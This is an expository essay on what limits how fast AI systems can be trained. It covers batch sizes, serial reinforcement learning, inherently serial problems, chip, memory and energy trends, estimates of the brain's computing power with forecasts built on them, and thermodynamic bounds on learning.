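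The batch size is the less certain of the two. If developers can use batches of 17 million tokens, the size Merrill and colleagues measured, instead of 4 million, the limit rises about 18-fold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also assumed in their main estimate that the critical batch size grows only as the sixth root of compute. The later finding that it grows with the square root of the amount of training text implies growth closer to the fourth root of compute. In their most optimistic case, with growth near the cube root, a training run at the limit would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. Developers would run out of money sooner, since even 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

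A newer kind of network, the mixture-of-experts model, makes communication between chips harder. It contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This reduces computing, but the chips still have to store all the experts and exchange tokens between them. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that training on their early system slowed down as they added experts, though the useful work per token hardly changed. Their redesigned system can train models with up to 1.2 trillion parameters on as many as 512 chips. They also tried to reduce delays by sending data while the chips were computing, but this sometimes slowed the computing so much that it lost more time than it saved.

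Current training runs are far from the limit set by steps that must come one after another. With batches of 4 million tokens, Qwen 3's 36 trillion training tokens would take 9 million steps. At 3.6 milliseconds per step, a 100-layer network could finish in nine hours if the developer had unlimited chips. Pretraining takes months because developers have a limited number of chips and use them to train the largest models they can. More chips could therefore make pretraining much faster, even if the chips themselves didn't improve.

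### Waiting for an attempt to finish

In reinforcement learning, a model often has to complete an attempt before anyone can score it. It generally has to make the first ninety-nine moves before it can find out what happens after the hundredth. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) points out that running many attempts at once gives a less noisy estimate of how good the model's choices are, but does not make any attempt finish sooner.

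Suppose an attempt at a long software task takes a million tokens, as Toby Ord guessed, and the model writes 100 tokens a second. Each attempt lasts nearly three hours. If the model needs 1,000 adjustments, and each has to wait for a new round of attempts, training takes about 116 days. A developer with enough chips could run a million attempts in each round, but training would still take about 116 days.

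Large rounds do have some value, because rewards depend partly on luck. This is one reason McCandlish and colleagues expected complex reinforcement learning tasks to have large critical batch sizes. OpenAI's Dota program learned from more than a million moments of play per batch.

Developers can shorten the wait by stopping an attempt early and having the model estimate how it would have ended, but if the estimate is wrong, the model can learn the wrong lesson. They can also start new attempts before the slowest ones finish. The model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself, which may have made mistakes the current version no longer makes.

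### Problems that do not split

Thinking can have the same bottleneck as training. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a group of people can do it in ten rounds by adding pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on. Liu and colleagues contrast easy Sudoku puzzles, where a solver can fill many blanks independently, with hard ones, where each blank depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but adding solvers speeds up only the easy ones.

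Computer scientists make this distinction precise using circuits of simple logic gates arranged in layers, where all the gates in a layer work at once. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if such circuits can solve every case of it while the number of gates in a layer grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and the number of layers grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of that size. They call every other problem inherently serial.

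The best candidates for inherently serial problems are the P-complete ones. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in P is P-complete if a computer can easily translate every other problem in P into it. If anyone found a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem, every problem in P would have one. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so Liu and colleagues have to assume it.

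One example starts with a row of black and white cells. The colour of each cell in the next row depends only on the three cells above it, so eight rules cover every case. With the set of rules known as Rule 110, the rows can carry out any computation that a computer can. There seems to be no general method for finding the colour of a cell far down the page that is much better than working out the rows in order. A physical system of billiard balls bouncing off walls and each other can also act as a computer, so there is probably no general shortcut for predicting where the balls will end up.

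Memory can shorten the chain of steps a little. Under Rule 110, a cell's colour ten rows down depends on 21 cells in the current row. Someone who had memorized the results for all 2 million patterns of 21 cells could jump ten rows at a time. But each extra row in the jump quadruples the number of patterns to memorize, so the method soon becomes impractical.

A language model has a fixed number of layers, and each layer does only a limited amount of work in sequence. A model with 100 layers cannot work through 10,000 dependent steps in a single pass unless the problem has a shortcut. Making the layers wider helps only if they become exponentially wide. The model can get more sequential steps by writing out its intermediate work. It makes a full pass for every token it writes and can use that token in the next pass, so writing 1,000 tokens gives it 1,000 passes in sequence.

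Experiments suggest that the number of sequential steps matters in practice. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four mathematics benchmarks in which a model did better with one long chain of reasoning than with a vote among several shorter chains that used the same total number of tokens. In another study, a network with eight layers controlled a simulated humanoid body better than one with four layers that were each 16 times wider.

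Repeated passes do not always help, though. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, may make hundreds of passes over each picture. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such a model still can't solve inherently serial problems, because a few passes get it almost as close to its final answer as many would.

Their broader hypothesis is that many important tasks, including mathematical reasoning and planning, need more serial computing, not just more parallel computing. The theory behind it covers exact answers in the hardest cases, but most cases in practice may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough. The theory also describes how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem. A school mathematics problem with six steps may fit comfortably into one pass, even if problems of the same kind with 10,000 steps do not.

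Faster hardware directly helps with serial problems because it shortens every step. In August 2025, the chip maker Cerebras announced that it could run OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at about 3,000 tokens a second. Someone would need about 15 minutes to read one second of that output aloud. Each Cerebras chip fills an entire silicon wafer, which keeps memory close to the processors and reduces the time spent moving data. At 3,000 tokens a second, the 116 days of reinforcement learning in the earlier example would take less than four days if the model were always generating text and never had to wait for a program to run.

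### Does the order of learning limit its speed?

Prerequisites might also force learning to happen in sequence. OMN argues in *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* that each step of training limits what the next step can teach, especially early on. In the earlier example, one has to learn multiplication before exponentiation.

The example is a little less strict than it sounds, because someone who can only add can still work out 3⁴ by adding three 3s to get 9, three 9s to get 27 and three 27s to get 81. (This is effectively multiplication, so OMN could fairly cite it as support.) Knowing how to multiply provides a shortcut. OMN describes multiplying by repeated addition in childhood, then memorizing the table for single digits and using it to multiply longer numbers. Learning the table takes time, but it shortens every later calculation.

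The theory of batch sizes expresses OMN's limit on each step mathematically. McCandlish and colleagues calculated that even an unlimited batch can lower the loss by only a certain amount in one step, and that a batch of roughly the critical size achieves half of that. But this limit applies to the usual training method, which uses only the slope of the loss at the current point. A method that also measured how the slope changes could take better steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that such methods might allow much larger batches, but full measurements of this kind normally take too much computation for large networks.

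One reader of OMN's essay suggested that a machine with enough memory could avoid the sequence by following millions of hypotheses at once. OMN replied that the machine would still have to construct those hypotheses. Go has far too many possible games to try them all, and programs succeeded by considering fewer but better moves. They had learned from a huge number of earlier games which moves were better.

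Many teams in the BabyLM contests sorted their training text from easy to hard, but this rarely helped, which suggests that the order of lessons doesn't determine how fast a network learns. Ordinary text already mixes simple sentences with difficult ones, so a network can probably learn whatever it is ready for from each batch. It may still learn some things before others, even when nobody arranges the lessons.

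Easy examples can help enormously when the usual data lacks them. On the earlier panel, with 1,000 switches and a lamp that gives the wrong reading one time in ten, no known method can feasibly find the switches that control the lamp from random settings. But if a teacher turns on one switch at a time and shows the lamp 21 times for each, the learner can take the majority reading for every switch and will get all 1,000 right about 99.9% of the time. The 21,000 readings can come in any order, or all at once on identical panels, because none depends on another.

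When some skills depend on others, the longest chain of prerequisites sets a minimum number of learning stages. A learner can work on unrelated skills at the same time, so the total amount to learn may be far larger than the length of that chain. Nobody has measured the chain that leads to general relativity, but even if it had 10,000 skills and each took 100 adjustments, a network making one adjustment every 3.6 milliseconds could learn them all in an hour. Prerequisites would make learning slow only if the chain were vastly longer than that, or if some skills required something besides computation, such as the result of an experiment.

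## What faster chips deliver, and how they compare with the brain

In 1965, chips with about 50 components had the lowest cost per component. Chips with fewer spread the cost of packaging over fewer components, and flaws were more likely to ruin chips with more. Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that this most economical number of components would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. He based the forecast on five data points. In 1975 he found that the industry had kept pace, and he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Chip makers then used his forecast to set their targets, which helped make it come true.

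The rate has roughly held ever since. The Rubin chip from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, has 336 billion transistors. Counting from Moore's 50 components, that is nearly 33 doublings in the 61 years to 2026, or one every 22 months. (This is slightly generous, because Rubin is two pieces of silicon joined in one package.)

Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip now adds less to the speed of a single processor than it once did. Moore pointed out that smaller circuits could run faster without using more power per unit of area, and for decades they did. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the speed of a single processor grew about a hundredfold per decade until around 2004, and only about twofold per decade after that.

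Heat stopped clock speeds from rising as they once had. A chip's power consumption is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. Cutting the voltage by 30% halves the power, so engineers could then double the clock speed without producing more heat. By 2004 they could hardly lower the voltage further, because transistors were leaking too much current when switched off. At a fixed voltage, doubling the clock speed doubles the heat. On the old trend, a processor from 2024 would have been 10,000 times faster than one from 2004, but clocks still run at a few gigahertz.

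Designers now use the extra transistors to do more operations in each clock cycle. NVIDIA's 2025 GB300 chip has about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100, by Epoch AI's measure, but its clock is less than 1.5 times as fast. Nearly all the improvement comes from parallel computing, which does little to speed up steps that must be done in sequence.

Chips have also become faster by doing less precise arithmetic, which neural networks tolerate well. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 4 quadrillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 quadrillion with 8-bit and 35 quadrillion with 4-bit. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* concludes that there is little or no room to shrink the numbers further.

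### Money, power and memory

NVIDIA's top AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016. Its 2022 successor, the H100, cost $34,000 but did 17 times as much computing per dollar. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

The improvement comes partly from designers devoting more and more of each chip to the multiplications that neural networks need. Gains of that kind should run out once the chip does little else. Cheaper transistors don't explain the improvement, because the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, according to Sarah Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* (2023).

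An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, roughly as much as a microwave oven. A data centre also has to power its cooling and networks, and NVIDIA's plans allow for 40,000 Rubin chips per 100 megawatts, or 2,500 watts per chip. The computing a chip does per watt doubles every two to three years.

A chip running a language model is often idle while data arrives from memory, because writing each token requires moving the model's parameters from memory to the arithmetic circuits. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read 19.2 terabytes a second, so reading all of it takes 15 milliseconds. If the memory is full of 8-bit parameters and the model uses every one, the arithmetic for one token takes only about 33 microseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time. The chip could write a token for each of about 450 users in the same 15 milliseconds,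 but none of them would get their text sooner. To speed up one user's text, developers have to spread the model over many chips, each of which reads its own share.

Memory has long improved more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the rate at which chips read memory doubled every 4.1 years, while computing speed doubled every 2.3 years. The read rate now rises two- to threefold with each generation of chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, but the delay before the first data arrive has not improved.

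Constantin calculated that if slow memory became the main limit, the compute in a training run could grow only threefold by 2030, and a model worth calling GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040. The compute used to train leading language models has instead grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which means it triples about every eight months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Constantin had extrapolated from the slow improvement of ordinary memory, but every AI chip has its own stacks of much faster memory, so adding chips also adds memory speed. Epoch AI estimates that the combined reading speed of the memory shipped with AI chips has grown at least fourfold a year.

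These memory stacks are now hard to get, and in late 2025 their supply was perhaps the tightest constraint on the production of AI chips. Three companies make most of them and also supply the memory in phones, cars and game consoles. Demand for AI chips drove up prices in all of these industries in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That December, an executive vice president of Micron, one of the three companies, called the gap between demand and supply the most significant in his 25 years in the industry.

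### Buying more chips

Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute since 2018 to three factors. Each year, chips became 1.41 times faster, developers used 1.69 times as many, and training took 1.53 times as long. Over six years, these rates compound to chips that are 8 times faster, 23 times as many chips, and training runs 13 times as long, for about 2,300 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for a little over a quarter of that growth.

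Spending figures are consistent with this. Training compute has grown fivefold a year while training costs have risen 3.5-fold, so each dollar has bought about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. Developers got the rest of the growth in compute by spending more.

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because chips and methods improve while a long run is under way, and a competitor who starts later can finish first. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects leading developers to reach it around 2027. After that, they would have to buy even more chips to keep increasing training compute at the same rate.

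### Why brains can't simply grow or speed up

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a fifth of what a resting body uses. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an AI chip's clock ticks about two billion times. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, and light in an optical cable travels about two million times faster. The brain makes up for its slow parts with about 86 billion neurons all working at the same time.

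Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* explains why a bigger or faster brain would need a lot of extra energy and space. Signals have to travel further in a bigger brain. Thicker fibres carry them faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40% to its speed. Thicker fibres also take up more space. If the bundle connecting the brain's two halves grew enough to keep them as well connected as before, without longer delays, it would push them so far apart that the brain would gain nothing.

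Packing neurons closer together works better, and primate brains are already densely packed. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, but in primates neurons stay nearly the same size. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, while a human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms.

Neurons can't shrink much further. They produce their electrical pulses with ion channels, tiny valves in the cell membrane that heat alone can open. A nerve fibre needs many of these valves so that a few accidental openings don't trigger a pulse, and a thinner fibre has room for fewer. The brain's thinnest fibres probably already fire by accident about six times a second. If they were slightly thinner, they would fire by accident more than 100 times a second.

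Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist who helped calculate this limit, expects diminishing returns rather than a hard ceiling on what brains can do. Chips have a similar problem with heat and noise, but engineers can start again with a new material or design, while evolution has to work with the parts it has. Data centres also avoid the limit that the birth canal places on the size of human brains.

### How much computing does a brain do?

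Forecasters once predicted when human-level AI would arrive by estimating when computers would match the brain's speed. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec put the brain at about 10¹³ operations a second and expected a supercomputer to match human intelligence by 2010. The inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 signals a second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. He expected computers to reach that speed around 2019 and human-level AI to follow about ten years later, because he thought the software would take longer.

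Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure in 2002 without becoming intelligent. According to *Bio Anchors*, Eliezer Yudkowsky attributed this to Moravec having ignored training. A computer that runs only as fast as the brain and learns no more efficiently would take about as long to train as a child takes to grow up.

In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that Kurzweil had badly underestimated the brain's computing power. Kurzweil's calculation treats the brain's connections as passive cables, but experiments had since shown that the branches that receive a neuron's inputs can produce electrical spikes themselves, so a single neuron works much like a small neural network. Dettmers estimated that the brain performs about 10²¹ operations a second, not counting the work done by proteins and genes. He concluded that runaway machine intelligence was unlikely this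 century.

His figure describes what the brain's cells do, but a machine might do the same job with far less computation. A pocket calculator, for example, adds without imitating the neurons a person uses to add.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020), then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate this smaller number, the computing power needed to do anything a human brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. The first adds up the signals between neurons. The second takes a part of the brain whose job is fairly well understood, such as the retina, and scales up from the computing power a machine needs to do that job. The third works out an upper limit from the brain's energy use, and the fourth considers how much information the brain's parts can exchange.

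The first method counts the signals passing through the brain's connections. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, and each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second on average. Neurons can fire much faster than that, but the brain couldn't supply the energy for all of them to do so at once. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second.

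Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸. Much of this range exists because the estimates are for different things. In 2008, for example, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain would take 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP a second, depending on how much biological detail the simulation included.

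If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the brain does about 5 × 10¹³ operations a second per watt. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a figure of up to 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100, which would make the brain about 36 times as efficient. Compared with a data centre of Rubin chips working with 8-bit numbers, the brain would be about seven times as efficient.

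### A lifetime's computing

A person is about 32 years old after 10⁹ seconds. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, it has done 10²⁴ FLOP by then. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, it could do 32 years of a brain's computing in minutes or in decades, depending on which estimate of the brain's computing speed is right.

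| Estimate of the brain's speed | FLOP per second | FLOP in 10⁹ seconds | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Carlsmith's first method | 10¹³ | 10²² | 7 seconds |
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 11 minutes |
| High end of Carlsmith's first method | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 19 hours |
| Dettmers | 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 21 years |

Real training would take longer, since according to Constantin it uses 30 to 75% of a chip's top speed at best.

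Large training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP some time ago. The largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Its training took nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or almost 40 human lifetimes of brain computing on Carlsmith's central estimate. If he is roughly right, a shortage of raw computing no longer explains why language models need so much more text than people do, though it still might if Dettmers is right.

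Even on Carlsmith's estimate, a person does far more computing per word than the Llama model did. Dividing 10²⁴ FLOP by the 200 million tokens that people hear and read by adulthood gives 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per token, about 2,000 times what the model used. The true difference is smaller, because much of the brain's work has nothing to do with language. Kim and colleagues' experiments with repeated text and groups of models also used 200 million tokens, but only about 10²⁰ FLOP. Nobody has yet trained a model with both as few words and as much computing as a person uses. However, Kim and colleagues extrapolate that even unlimited compute would reduce the text needed only about fivefold, so present methods would probably waste most of the extra computing.

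### From brains to forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, built a forecast on his estimate. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020, using several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and give each a weight.
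2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that amount.
3. Estimate how much compute the largest training budget will buy each year, from chip prices and companies' willingness to spend.
4. Find the year in which the budget becomes large enough.

One of Cotra's anchors is the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. She adjusted it upward because the things people build are usually much less efficient than their natural counterparts. According to the French AI safety centre CeSIA, her median for this anchor was about 10²⁸ FLOP, and she gave it a weight of only 5%.

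Other anchors are based on a hypothetical neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain but learns no more efficiently than existing networks. The computing needed to train it depends on how many examples it needs and how long each one lasts. An example takes one second of computing if the network's performance can be measured within a second, but about 30 million times as much if the network has to run a business for a year first.

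The largest anchor, the evolution anchor, is the total computing done by all animals over the course of evolution, as Ahuja and Schmidt explain in a 2023 review. Cotra assumed that animals' nervous systems together did about 10²⁵ FLOP a second for some 10¹⁶ seconds (a few hundred million years), which makes 10⁴¹ FLOP. Colossus 2 would need about two trillion years to do that much computing.

The figure could be far too high, because most of this computing went into keeping worms and other small creatures alive, while engineers can aim directly at intelligence. It could also be too low, because it leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' environment. Yudkowsky thought the right figure for training lay somewhere between those for evolution and a human childhood, which differ by 17 powers of ten.

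Cotra's median forecast was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions with data from 2020 to 2025 and finds that she underestimated the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to about 2040. Faster growth brings the date forward whichever anchor is right, but it doesn't show which one is. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, going from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10⁴¹ would take 24 years.

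## Heat, energy and the physical limits on learning

A computer has to give off heat when it erases information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum in 1961. For each bit, it is

**kT ln 2**

where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

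Landauer's principle follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Before erasure a bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0, so its entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, has fallen. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the bit lost, which they do by absorbing heat.

Copying a bit into blank memory loses no information, and the machine can undo it. *Dissipative Learning* (2026) notes that Charles Bennett extended Landauer's argument to show that computation can be reversible and so avoid the heat released by erasure. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) describes two limits on this. Someone has to prepare the blank memory, and a machine that reuses its own memory must erase it first. The heat also approaches zero only if the machine runs infinitely slowly.

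Learning normally involves a lot of erasing, because a learner condenses many examples into a few parameters and discards the examples. In *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026) calculated the minimum energy needed to find the slope of a line through a set of points. The computer starts with two numbers per point and keeps only the slope, so the minimum energy grows almost in proportion to the number of points. A million points stored as pairs of 32-bit numbers contain at most 64 million bits, and Landauer's minimum for erasing them is at most 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Noisy points take more energy to erase than clean ones because their digits are less predictable.

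### Energy and speed

Landauer's principle limits energy, not speed. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd derived a limit on speed from quantum mechanics:

**operations per second ≤ 2E / πħ**

E is the energy the computer contains, which it does not necessarily use up, and ħ is a constant of about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The more energy a logic gate has, the faster it can switch. The maximum total operations per second is the same whether a computer concentrates its energy in one very fast gate or spreads it over many slower ones.

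A one-kilogram computer could do at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. To reach that limit, it would have to turn its entire mass into energy, as much as a 21-megaton bomb releases, and compute with all of it. Lloyd left open whether anyone could build such a machine. In the last lines of his article, which Clark (2000) quoted on a mailing list, Lloyd calculated that Moore's law would take 250 years to close the gap between the computers of the time and this limit. He thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long.

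### What a neuron can learn from a teacher

In *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks*, Goldt and Seifert (2017) applied thermodynamics to learning. Their learner is a single artificial neuron, the student, which receives a set of signals that are each +1 or −1. It multiplies each signal by an adjustable weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total, +1 or −1. A second neuron, the teacher, works the same way but has fixed, random weights. The student receives examples with the teacher's outputs and adjusts its weights to reproduce those outputs. The model treats the student's weights as physical parts in warm surroundings, so they jitter, and moving them can give off heat.

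Goldt and Seifert measured learning by how much the student's answer to a new example reveals about the teacher's answer. This is zero bits for a student that guesses and one bit for a student that always agrees with the teacher. They proved that

**information learned ≤ ΔS + ΔQ**

where ΔS is the change in the entropy of one weight and ΔQ is the heat that weight gives off, divided by the temperature. Together they make up the total entropy that the weight produces. Dividing the information by this total gives the efficiency of learning, which can't exceed 1. The proof covers students with a single weight and very large networks.

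A student with one weight can get arbitrarily close to an efficiency of 1 if the force on the weight builds up slowly enough, because the weight then gives off almost no heat. Its entropy still rises, because it now settles in one of two positions depending on the teacher. This is like copying a bit into blank memory, and the heat is released later, when someone resets the weight to learn another rule.

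Large networks are much less efficient. Goldt and Seifert studied Hebbian learning, a method modelled on biology that strengthens a weight whenever its signal matches the correct answer. With thousands of signals, each answer carries little information about any one weight, so the force on a weight keeps switching between the right direction and the wrong one. As a result, the weight keeps producing heat after the network has stopped improving. Even excluding this steady background heat, the efficiency of Hebbian learning peaked at about 0.2, as did that of two methods that adjust the weights only after mistakes.

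At the peak, the student's weights gain about half as much information about the teacher's weights as the bound allows, and only about 40% of this information shows up in the student's answers. In an earlier paper, *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning* (2016), Goldt and Seifert had the neuron memorize random answers. Hebbian learning in large networks fell short of full efficiency there too, even when it ran infinitely slowly.

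Their inequality limits how much a learner can learn for each unit of entropy it produces. It does not include time, so a learner that can get rid of heat faster can also learn faster.

### From untrained to trained

Seroussi, Alemi and colleagues (2023), in *Speed Limits for Deep Learning*, used a related inequality that does contain time:

**training time ≥ squared distance / entropy produced**

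The distance is how far training has to move the parameters. Networks usually start with random parameters, so the distance is between two distributions, one of possible starting points and one of possible end points. The squared distance is the smallest average squared movement that could turn the first distribution into the second. If the starting point is fixed and training has no noise, this is the squared distance between the start and end points, and the entropy produced equals the fall in the loss.

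In the idealized, noise-free version of the training that Seroussi and colleagues studied, the parameters move downhill at a speed equal to the slope, so the loss falls at a rate equal to the speed squared. Suppose the parameters have to travel 10 units while the loss falls by 20. To finish in 5 units of time, they need an average speed of 2, which lowers the loss by an average of at least 4 per unit of time, or at least 20 in total. A faster trip would require the loss to fall by more than 20, so training takes at least 10²/20 = 5 units of time.

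Seroussi and colleagues calculated the exact limit for linear regression and for extremely wide neural networks, whose parameters each change so little that the mathematics becomes linear. A wide network's training time can stay within a constant factor of the minimum if its initial errors are spread fairly evenly over quickly and slowly learned patterns. If most of the error is in the quickly learned patterns, the gap between training time and the minimum widens as the dataset grows.

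They also trained small image-recognition networks on up to 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten categories. At first the loss fell quickly but accuracy improved little, which was inefficient by their measure. After that, training time stayed within a roughly constant factor of the minimum, and the parameters moved along a nearly straight path.

This means that, for the same fall in loss, no other way of scoring errors would take the parameters from the same start to the same finish much sooner. Much faster training may still be possible, because another network might have parameters with less far to move, or might learn from fewer pictures. The networks in the experiment also weren't very good, with a final accuracy of 47% on 5,000 pictures.

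The unit of time is also arbitrary. Seroussi and colleagues point out that scaling up the loss, or the size of each adjustment, shortens the minimum time in proportion. Developers can't keep making the adjustments larger because the parameters start to overshoot, which the formula doesn't account for. The formula therefore can't give a minimum number of steps until someone has found the largest safe adjustment by other means, and it can't give a minimum number of seconds at all.

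### Entropy that is not heat

In Seroussi and colleagues' work, "temperature" is the amount of random noise in training, and "entropy" describes how the distribution of parameters changes. Physicists borrow these terms because the equations for noisy training resemble those for particles moving in a warm fluid. Neither term refers to the heat of a chip, so the same training program produces the same entropy on an old chip as on a new one that uses a tenth of the electricity. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) acknowledges that the meaning of entropy production in deep learning has been unclear.

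The heat Goldt and Seifert analyze is real only in a device whose weights are physical parts like the ones in their paper. A chip that simulates the neuron they describe gives off far more heat, and the amount depends on the chip's circuits.

In *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I*, Okanohara (2026) proposes an "epistemic speed limit", under which the entropy produced is at least the squared distance divided by the training time. This is close to a rearrangement of Seroussi and colleagues' inequality. Halving the training time therefore doubles the minimum entropy produced. Okanohara explains in a footnote that this entropy measures movement between distributions and differs from the usual kind, which involves heat.

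Okanohara concludes that claims of "arbitrarily explosive intelligence growth" assume that learning produces no entropy, that time is unlimited or that the theory's assumptions fail. Under the theory, faster learning produces more entropy, but this limits speed only if there is a maximum on the entropy a learner can produce, and the theory doesn't set one. Okanohara calls the conclusion conceptual and accepts that rapid improvement remains possible. He also suggests that ordering lessons by difficulty helps because it smooths the path of learning, although sorting training text this way rarely helped in the BabyLM contests.

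*Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics* (Kobayashi and Dechant, September 2026) derives a limit on how much a network can learn in each step. Learning here means that the network's parameters gain information about the source of the data, such as the true slope of a line when the network sees only noisy points. The paper measures this information as Fisher information, which describes how precisely someone could estimate the slope from the parameters alone.

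The gain in each step can't exceed the sum of two terms. The first is how strongly the average adjustment depends on the true slope, compared with the random variation between batches. The second is how strongly that random variation itself depends on the slope. For the line, the second term fades as training proceeds and the limit approaches

**batch size × variance of the inputs / variance of the noise**

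With 100 examples in a batch, inputs of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.25, this comes to 400 units per step. The 100 examples contain exactly that much information about the slope, so the speed limit in this case is the familiar statistical rule that a step can't provide more information than its examples contain.

The network reached this limit after about 400 steps, then gained less and less because each new adjustment partly overwrites what the network learned from earlier ones. By Kobayashi and Dechant's formulas, its information levels off at 80,000 units, the amount in 200 batches, however long training continues. Smaller adjustments would raise that level, but the network would need more steps to reach it. Gregory similarly suspected that animals learn slowly to cope with noise. Kobayashi and Dechant tested the limit only on models that are linear in their parameters, though the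 inequality also applies to other networks.

### How far away the limits are

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and retains 10 bits in each, or 10¹³ bits in all, after a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that current AI systems do 10¹² to 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The table uses the lower figure and compares it with two minimums from Landauer's principle.

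| What the energy pays for | Energy for the whole run |
|---|---|
| Acquiring the 10¹³ bits that the model keeps | 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules |
| Erasing 16 bits in each of the 10²⁶ operations | 5 × 10⁶ joules |
| Running current chips | 10¹⁴ joules |

The first amount would lift a grain of salt about five centimetres. The second is a little over a kilowatt-hour, and the third is 28 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 2,600 American homes use in a year.

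For each operation, chips use about 20 million times the minimum energy needed to erase 16 bits. If their efficiency keeps doubling every two to three years, they will reach that minimum in about 50 to 75 years. The rest of the gap, a factor of more than 10¹⁴, exists because training discards nearly everything it computes. Better chips can't close that part unless they compute reversibly or otherwise avoid erasing bits.

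Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, calculated what such a device might achieve. Elastic links connect the layers of his network, and the whole device settles into an answer like a set of springs coming to rest. If its inputs change slowly enough, answering a question uses no energy. Learning always uses at least a few kT per parameter, because what the device has learned has to stand out from the jitter caused by heat. When Tkachenko simulated a small network learning to read handwritten digits, it learned nothing if the energy per parameter fell below about kT.

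For a model with 671 billion parameters, kT per parameter adds up to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules for the whole of training. This leaves out the energy needed to store the parameters and feed in the data. Running the device faster also takes more energy, and if the inputs change faster than it can settle, its answers become useless. Tkachenko also notes that developers can copy a trained digital model almost for free, which they could not do with a network of springs.

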